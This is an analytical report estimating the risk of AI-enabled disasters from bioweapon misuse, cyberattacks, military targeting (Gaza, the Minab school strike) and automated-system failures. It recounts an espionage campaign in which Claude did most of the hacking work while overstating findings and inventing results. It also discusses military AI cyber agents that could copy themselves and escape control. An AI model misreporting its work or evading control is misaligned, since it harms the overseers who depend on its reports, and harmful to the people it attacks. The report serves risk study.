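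Sceptics often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is dangerous. Jia, Bostock and Mak write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial supports the sceptics to some extent, because about 94% of all participants failed to finish the core tasks. But the protection this gives depends on how many people try. A barrier that stops 94% of people would usually stop everyone if three tried in a year, but about 18 would get past it if 300 tried.

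The argument about intent therefore matters more. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament saw little reason for anyone to choose a biological weapon, since it is hard to develop and impossible to aim. Others replied that this wouldn't deter a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately. The low base rate suggests that such groups are rare, but it may also be low because many people found the work too hard and gave up. If so, easier access to the skills would lead to more attempts, as Righetti's model assumes.

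Attackers also have to persist. The participants in the 2025 study thought that only about 35% of people who set out to make a biological weapon alone would still be working on it after three months, and about 5% after a year. Roughly half of past terrorist plots lasted three months, which suggests more persistence. AI could raise the risk by saving time, because someone who makes progress faster has less time to become discouraged. In the trial, the AI group finished one task about six days sooner.

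### What companies report about their newest models

AI companies publish their own assessments in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

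In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at the lower level but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty". The lower level resembles Righetti's scenario, but Anthropic does not estimate how many more people would succeed, so its judgement can't be converted into an annual risk.

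The latest version, from November 2026, comes in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but the public one, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Such safeguards also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology.

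As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it could help a beginner do serious harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. This matters because the experts' 0.4% forecast assumed effective protection against jailbreaks.

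Trained scientists may be among the people who misuse these models. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biology research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). In Righetti's model, biology PhDs are less than 0.1% of the people but account for about 70% of the risk without the new AI capabilities. No trial like Hong and colleagues' supports the estimate that AI would double their success rate. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, and expects such trials to be substantially harder to design and run.

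## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks do billions of dollars of damage?

Cyberattacks did billions of dollars of damage before AI could give hackers much help. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disabled their computers. *Wired* reported in 2018 that the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Six of the largest corporate victims, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, together lost about $2.3 billion, so most of the estimate comes from losses that are harder to check.

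A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost less, but its cost is better documented. The company stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses large cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Most of this was lost output at the company and its suppliers. The centre counted more than 5,000 affected organisations.

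NotPetya and the Jaguar Land Rover attack both did enough damage to pass the $1 billion threshold that Metaculus and Manifold use, but NotPetya did only about a tenth of the $100 billion in LEAP's question. If hackers used AI to repeat NotPetya, it would count as military use, because the US and British governments blamed the original on Russia's military. Criminal hackers claimed the Jaguar Land Rover attack, so a repeat of that one would be misuse.

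### How losses can grow without a disaster

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of cyber-enabled crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, or about $20,700 per complaint, according to Morris in *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*. If the figures in AllMind AI's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* are right, more than half of the losses came from fake investments (about $8.65 billion) and emails that tricked businesses (about $3.05 billion).

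LEAP's experts forecast the losses that victims would report to the FBI in later years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

| AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts forecast 52% higher losses in 2031 with rapid progress than with slow progress, but in both cases they expected losses to grow more slowly than in recent years. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year, and would reach about $86 billion in 2031 at that rate. The median forecast implies growth of about 22% a year with rapid progress and 14% with slow progress. With rapid progress, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more.

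Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. This kind of crime can grow a lot without causing a large disaster. If AI tripled the number of frauds and the average loss stayed at $20,700, the FBI's total would pass $60 billion, but no single fraud would be larger. A single attack that caused $1 billion in damage would equal about 48,000 average losses.

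The worldwide total is far larger than the FBI's. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 earlier estimates and puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Cybercrime costs individuals about $200 billion of this and businesses another $200 billion, and extra spending on defence makes up the rest. On these figures, a 20% rise caused by AI would add $100 billion a year, equal to LEAP's threshold for a single event. But the data are too poor to detect a rise of that size directly, because many victims never report their losses.

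Forecasters therefore can't estimate the chance of a billion-dollar event from the yearly totals. NotPetya and the Jaguar Land Rover attack were so expensive because they stopped work at companies that many others depended on. AI's ability to break into computer systems is more relevant to such events than its ability to write convincing emails.

### What hackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model, Claude, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours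 and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At those rates, one person could supervise at least six operations at once.

The campaign succeeded against only "a handful" of its targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company could see only how the group used Claude, and it gave no estimate of the damage in dollars. Spying can do serious harm without stopping anyone's work, so even a much more successful campaign might not meet a financial threshold. It is also unclear whether this was human misuse or military use, because Anthropic does not say whether the group was under military command.

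Two months before Anthropic detected the campaign, about 50 experts from government, industry and academia met in Washington to discuss AI and cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed AI had so far made only an incremental difference to attackers. One participant pointed out that criminals already make plenty of money without AI and have little reason to change methods that work. This explains why adoption has been slow, but it is a weaker guide to future adoption, because an AI that does most of the work of an attack also makes the attack cheaper.

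Models have improved considerably since then. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months.

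The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

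Benchmarks are also weak evidence about attacks on well-defended targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, but the journalist Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Most companies whose failure would cost billions presumably have better defences than a test network, although Jaguar Land Rover's defences did not protect it.

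### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many people feared that hackers would break into a large part of the web at once. Researchers using AI had shown how to exploit two old flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months helping the largest web hosts prepare before it released the fixes publicly on 21 October.

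Hackers tried to exploit the PHP2Shell bug at once. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked by 22 October. Dozens of experts gave Greig (2026) the same account a day later for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*. By 26 October some attacks were confirmed to have succeeded, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation, according to the SC Media UK headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

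Early reports of damage proved unreliable. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, where it also saw signs of AI agents at work, but it later withdrew the link, according to an update to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). On 28 October, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries. That would be a serious intrusion, but a tiny fraction of the damage people had feared. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted.

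Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits early, confidential work with web hosts for the mild outcome but also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that precautions made the difference, because hackers could have broken into a huge number of neglected websites if the flaws had been easy to exploit. This argument is convincing for websites whose hosts had not installed the fixes. If Hunt is right, the outcome was mild because the flaws that AI helped to find happened to be hard to exploit, and a flaw that was easier to exploit could do far more damage.

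Some of the cost of such a scare comes from the response. Japanese banks went offline, presumably as a precaution, although officials had seen no successful attack. If precautions like these cost $1 billion, forecasters would need a rule on whether to count the loss as damage from AI.

### A forecast of state attacks on infrastructure

One forecasting question specified in advance that purely defensive shutdowns would not count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in any of 19 large economies before 1 July 2026. The final forecast of its 67 forecasters was 4%, and the question resolved No.

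For damage, the question required only a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million, which is a thousandth of the threshold on Metaculus. The other conditions were harder to meet. A credible source had to attribute the attack to a state or a state-linked group and describe it as relying substantially on AI. The question excluded attacks by criminals and pure espionage, so the campaign by Anthropic's users would not have counted even if it had happened in 2026.

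The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The 4% forecast was the last one before the question closed, when hardly any time remained for an attack. The question was also open for little more than six months. Even with a 50% chance of a qualifying attack each year, there would be about a 69% chance of seeing none in that time.

### How to model the damage

A forecaster can also build an estimate from its parts, as Righetti did for biological attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. For each, they multiplied four numbers:

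1. How many attackers there are.
2. How many attacks each one attempts in a year.
3. What share of attempts succeed.
4. How much damage a successful attack does.

In a made-up example, 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the total would be about $253 million, five times as much. Moderate increases in all four numbers can therefore add more damage than a large increase in one of them.

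An attack fails if any essential step fails, so its success rate is the product of the chances of success at each step. If an attack has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time, more than twice as often.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each number for attackers without useful AI, from past incidents and expert review. They then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain tasks on two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play the part of five different experts.

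In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. None of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The human experts expected AI to add much more ransomware damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much, so the results for the other scenarios may be too low. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against reading them as a forecast.

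The model's damage estimate was significantly higher again for AI that could solve every task on the two benchmarks. In late 2025, the best AI model solved 55% of the tasks on one of them, Cybench. By June 2026, Mythos Preview solved essentially all of them, according to Epoch AI. The higher estimate doesn't necessarily apply now, because it is for attackers who can use the AI without restrictions, and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview.

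Expected damage per year doesn't determine the chance of a large attack. An average of $1 billion a year could mean 2,000 attacks that each do $500,000 of damage, or a 10% chance each year of one attack as costly as NotPetya. Forecasting a disaster requires estimating how likely a single attack is to cause different amounts of damage, especially extreme losses. The most relevant scenarios are those in which AI lets attackers go after larger and better-defended targets.

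### Does AI help defenders as much?

A model that can find a flaw for a hacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. Palo Alto Networks said models like Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Some participants at the Washington meeting expected defenders to fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. Defenders also have better access to the strongest models, as long as AI companies restrict who can use them.

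But finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. The PHP Foundation was receiving more reports of flaws but had about the same number of contributors. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws from 17 October, four days before the public fix, and many servers were still vulnerable at the end of the month. LEAP's respondents who forecast high losses likewise thought old systems and human error would keep defenders at a disadvantage.

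AI may also help defenders prevent some kinds of damage more than others. The Federation of American Scientists reports that participants expected attackers to rely more on deceiving people as software became harder to break into. That shift would increase total yearly fraud but could make a billion-dollar event less likely, because a scammer usually deceives companies one by one, while one flaw in common software can expose thousands at once. A billion-dollar event could become more likely if large companies fix their software quickly and their smaller suppliers don't, because an attack on one essential supplier can stop a whole industry.

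### Has AI caused a billion-dollar attack?

There appears to be no public report of a single AI-enabled cyberattack that cost more than $1 billion. The investor-run State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* mentions deepfake frauds that cost companies tens of millions of dollars each, less than a tenth of that amount. AI's role in a larger attack could go unreported, though, because victims can rarely see which tools an attacker used.

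An AI-enabled attack could do billions of dollars of damage even if AI makes attacks no more destructive, as long as AI becomes a normal tool of the hackers who would have carried them out anyway. Counting only the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, criminals carried out one billion-dollar attack in the nine years from 2017 to 2025. If AI played a substantial part in half of such attacks in future, the yearly chance would be 1 in 18, and the chance of at least one from 2027 to 2031 would be about 25%. But this estimate depends heavily on which attacks one counts. Criminals also attacked the American payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, which cost its owner about $3 billion, and including that attack raises the estimate to about 45%.

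## How much of the risk comes from military use of AI?

Intent to kill doesn't distinguish types of military disaster the way it does for civilian ones, because armies kill people deliberately. A criminal who uses AI to kill 200 people has misused it. An officer who uses AI to find an enemy barracks and kills 200 soldiers there may be following a lawful order, with software the army bought for that purpose. If the building turns out to be a school, the officer meant to kill soldiers, not the people inside. This report counts both strikes as military use, although rules written for misuse or malfunction often don't clearly cover either.

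AI could add to the deaths in a war in three ways:

- *Faster or larger killing*: AI finds targets more quickly, so an army can strike more of the people it wants to strike.
- *Wrong targets*: the software, or the people using it, mistake civilians or friendly forces for the enemy.
- *Escalation*: AI speeds up a crisis until leaders start or widen a war they would otherwise have avoided.

In an ordinary war, AI could cause the most deaths by speeding up killing, without anyone calling it an AI disaster, because the attacker would think it had worked as intended. Strikes on the wrong targets get investigated, so most of the evidence is about them. Escalation could kill far more people than either faster killing or wrong targets, but the only evidence forecasters have about it comes from near misses.

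### Mistakes with automated weapons before modern AI

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But sailors reported that it was descending towards them, and one of them linked it to a military code that probably came from a fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, gave the order to fire. Navy investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The design may still have contributed, because the large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing. Sailors had to work that out by comparing altitude figures on a smaller display.

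During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, software errors led American Patriot air-defence batteries to shoot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three aircrew. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide and no direct link to headquarters, fired. Ten days later, Patriot computers showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the order launched a missile, which hit the Hornet. Three deaths are far below any threshold for a large disaster, but the same software mistake about an airliner could have killed hundreds of people.

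The best-known near miss came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and because ground radar had picked up nothing.

None of these systems used machine learning, so whether the incidents belong in the base rate for AI disasters depends on how broadly one defines AI. They still help us understand how people respond to a machine's warning when they have little time. Petrov doubted a false alarm, the Patriot crew acted on one, and the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data.

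### AI targeting in Gaza and drones in Ukraine

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds approving a target. If those figures are right, the system wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

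Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by late 2025, but nobody has established how many resulted from an AI recommendation. The officers described both faster killing and wrong targets, and said commanders had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Many civilians could therefore have died in strikes where the software had identified the right man.

One strike is better documented. *The New York Times* reported in April 2025 that Israeli intelligence could not find Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, until officers used an AI tool that analysed the sound of his phone calls and gave them an approximate location. On 31 October 2023, Israel bombed that part of the Jabaliya refugee camp, killing Biari and, by the count the newspaper cited, more than 125 civilians. This account comes from Israeli and American officials rather than a public investigation.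 If it is accurate, AI contributed to more than 100 deaths while working as its users intended.

In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. A person has usually chosen the target already. UN monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, but pilots watching a video feed flew most of those drones, and there appears to be no public count of deaths from autonomous ones. Each drone carries a small charge, so a single attack rarely kills many people. Autonomy could greatly increase total deaths without producing an event that kills 100 people, unless a forecasting question counts deaths over several months as one event.

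### The strike on a school in Minab

Two American cruise missiles hit the Minab school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). The conflict monitor Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. Early reports gave higher figures, such as "at least 175" in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026). That article also reported a preliminary Pentagon finding of a "targeting error".

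The error seems to have begun with old data. The school stood on land that was once part of a military base. A fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and it had a painted sports field, according to The New York Times (2026). Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as a military target when they reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. An analyst had noted the changes years earlier, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information.

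The dispute is about what the software did next. Central Command planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and suggests which unit should attack each target, and how. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

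Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN's sources said in July that the targeting platform had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

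That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's investigation, as described in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about the site, and it did not. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program, or were so general that staff stopped noticing them. People overrode a working safeguard if CNN's sources are right, or relied on one that didn't exist if Bloomberg's are. AI did not mistake an image of a school for a barracks in either account, so Erfan's headline is overstated. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

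The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 23 October, but a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. This fits the explanation about old data, since officers who believed the label would have aimed at the building itself. The finding does not establish whether AI put the building on the list.

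AI may also have contributed by speeding up targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Suppose one in every 1,000 sites in a database has a dangerously outdated label. An army that strikes 100 sites a day would hit such a site about once every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 would hit about one a day, even if the software added no errors. Having less time to check each target would make such strikes more likely. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the military's ability to cross-check them was eroding.

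An article on the legal site Lawfare makes a good case that the problem is how the Defense Department conducts strikes, not whether AI is in the targeting chain. It compares Minab with a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed 10 civilians. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who check for harm to civilians, and none of them assessed the school. Better software could prevent some mistakes, and Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Whether AI leads to more or fewer wrong strikes depends on whether armies use the time it saves to check targets or to hit more of them.

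### AI agents as military cyber weapons

Armed forces could also do great damage through cyberattacks. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider AI agents that plan and carry out entire cyber operations on their own. They think researchers have worried too much about armed robots, because a drone that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a software agent can copy itself and keep attacking.

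Dubber and Lazar first argue that such agents are feasible. They divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final goal, and find that AI tools can already handle the first six with little or no help. In their example, a state tells an agent to disrupt an election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission, learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, and wipes the servers the day before printing.

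They then argue that states have reasons to build agents like this and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, since threatening those services gives a state leverage over its rivals. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Competition would push states to deploy the agents before testing them fully, and an agent that escaped control would already be equipped to attack essential services. Such a disaster would involve both military use and loss of control, but it belongs under military use here because armed forces deployed the agent.

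The main objection is that the seventh stage, where the agent decides what to do with its access, may be much harder than the others. Dubber and Lazar concede that this is the weakest link and that no public evidence shows that anyone has deployed such an agent. People made the most important decisions even in the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic detected. Models have improved since, so this obstacle will probably not last.

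Copying may be harder than the argument assumes. The most capable models need expensive, specialised computers, so an escaped agent could not run on an ordinary office computer it hacked. It would have to find and keep access to powerful hardware, which owners can switch off. This need for hardware is similar to the drone's need for fuel, but it will matter less as smaller models become more capable.

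### AI in nuclear command

Garcia (2026) argues in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that the gravest danger from military AI is its use in nuclear command and control. AI in early-warning systems could produce false alarms. Faster operations would leave leaders less time to check whether an alarm was real, and they might feel compelled to authorise a response before they understood the situation. Garcia also shares Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence.

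Nuclear powers do seem to agree that people should decide on a launch. The American and Chinese presidents said so together in November 2024. Dubber and Lazar take such statements as a sign that the worst scenarios are politically unpopular. But Garcia is mostly concerned about the information that reaches leaders, which a promise to keep a human in charge of launching does not improve. The Soviet system of 1983 could not launch anything either, but it was dangerous because it might have led someone with that power to order a launch.

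AI might make false alarms rarer by comparing satellite, radar and other data, as Petrov did. The net effect depends on how much leaders trust the AI. For example, with invented numbers, if AI cut false alarms from four a decade to two but doubled the chance that leaders act on each one from 0.1% to 0.2%, the risk would stay the same. Nobody has good data on either number. A forecaster can reasonably assume that nuclear escalation adds little to the chance of an AI disaster that kills 100 people but accounts for much of the chance of one that kills 100 million.

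### Has a military AI disaster already happened?

Military events with more than 100 deaths and some AI involvement have very probably happened already. The table applies three causal tests to the deadliest cases.

| Event | Deaths | AI played some part | Deaths would not have happened without AI | AI made the main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | 290 | Only if older automation counts as AI | Doubtful: the crew misread correct data | No |
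| Jabaliya, 2023 | More than 125 | Yes, according to officials | Probably: other methods had not found Biari | No: the tool found the right man |
| Minab, 2026 | 157 | Yes, according to people involved in the inquiry | Unknown: the false label came from a database | No evidence that it did |

Jabaliya meets the middle test better than Minab does, although people usually describe Minab as an AI failure. AI can be essential to a strike because it works well, so a forecaster who considers only malfunctioning weapons will miss deaths of this kind.

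The forecast depends heavily on which test is used. Counting Jabaliya and Minab gives two events in the five years from 2022 to 2026, or 0.4 a year. If such events occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one between 2027 and 2031 is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. If only Jabaliya counts, the rate is 0.2 a year and the chance is about 63%. If AI must have made the main error, there are no events to count, but this doesn't show that the risk is negligible, because even at 0.2 events a year there is a 37% chance of none in five years.

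These estimates are rough because they rest on only two events. The true number may be higher, because armies don't always record when they use AI. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that an official at Central Command said machine learning had helped to identify them, but Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The two events counted here were both strikes in the first month of a major air campaign, so the chance of another depends heavily on whether a country with similar software goes to war.

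The expert forecasters on the LEAP panel seem to have applied a strict test for what counts as an AI-driven event. They answered a question about such an event with 50 deaths about three months after Minab, and their medians imply only about a 16% chance of one by the end of 2031. If they had counted every strike in which AI helped to choose the target, their figure could hardly have been so low. Military use would then probably have made up most of their short-term forecast, because misuse has not yet caused a known event of that size.

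## How often have automated systems caused large disasters by their own decisions?

Malfunctions in civilian automated systems have caused very few large disasters. The clearest candidates are two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019 after flight software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Each crash passes a threshold of 100 deaths. But engineers had written every rule the software followed, so it is debatable whether it was AI, and the base rate for civilian malfunction depends mostly on whether it counts as AI.

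### How software brought down two airliners

The software, called MCAS, was meant to make the 737 MAX handle smoothly when it was close to a stall, where the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. A sensor on the side of the plane measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any order from the pilots.

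The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes much the same sequence in both crashes:

1. The sensor wrongly showed that the nose was far too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots pulled the nose back up, but the false reading continued, so MCAS pushed it down again.
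4. The faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.
5. The plane went into a dive from which the pilots could not recover.

MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, which lasted 13 minutes, and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, which lasted six. The Lion Air plane had developed the same fault on a flight the day before. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told that crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it.

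In 2016, late in the design of MCAS, Boeing raised the system's limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

Boeing's military refuelling tanker already had a safer version of MCAS that used two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Boeing's *What does MCAS do?* explains that the 737 MAX now has similar protections.

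### Does fixed-rule software count as AI?

MCAS would probably not count as AI under European law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a chess program that searches for moves by fixed rules. They do count expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, so a program that diagnoses patients from their symptoms can be AI. MCAS seems closer to the chess program, since it checked flight data against fixed limits.

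The guidelines are not binding, and the line they draw is hard to apply. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, complained that the examples in an earlier draft had no obvious logic. The chess and medical programs illustrate the problem, because both apply human rules to a new situation.

Incident databases use a looser definition of AI. The OECD's machine-written entry *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classifies MCAS as AI partly because it adjusted the plane autonomously. That criterion might also include simple automatic controls, such as thermostats. The AI Incident Database also lists the crashes, as *Incident 3*, with a note that it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning.

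The crashes, like the older military incidents, are useful evidence even if MCAS was not AI, because a system trained on data can also act on one bad reading. But the record of older software may understate the risk from newer systems, because engineers can inspect fixed rules line by line and can't do the same with a large neural network.

### Four failures that mainly cost money

The 2010 "flash crash" began when an investment company used a program to sell futures contracts, which are bets on future share prices. Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010) reports that the company sold 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* (2010), the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 900. But its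 own sales increased the volume, so it sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) gives this loop as the cause of the crash. About $1 trillion of market value disappeared for a few minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Flash Crash One Year Later* (2011), and most of it soon came back.

No part of the selling program had broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from safety engineering that is designed for accidents of this kind. An analyst maps what controls each process, which commands it can give and what feedback it receives. For each command, the analyst then asks what would happen if it:

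- didn't come when it was needed,
- came when it wasn't needed,
- came at the wrong time, or
- lasted too long or stopped too soon.

Applied to the flash crash, the method would show that the program kept selling for too long because its only feedback was trading volume, which its own sales had inflated. For a sale of similar size within the previous year, the same company had set the program to consider price and time as well. However, Barrett and colleagues leave out interactions between separate AI systems. Their analysis would therefore miss part of what happened in 2010, when other firms' programs were also trading, and most of what happens in a blackout where five power companies' agents all disconnect at once.

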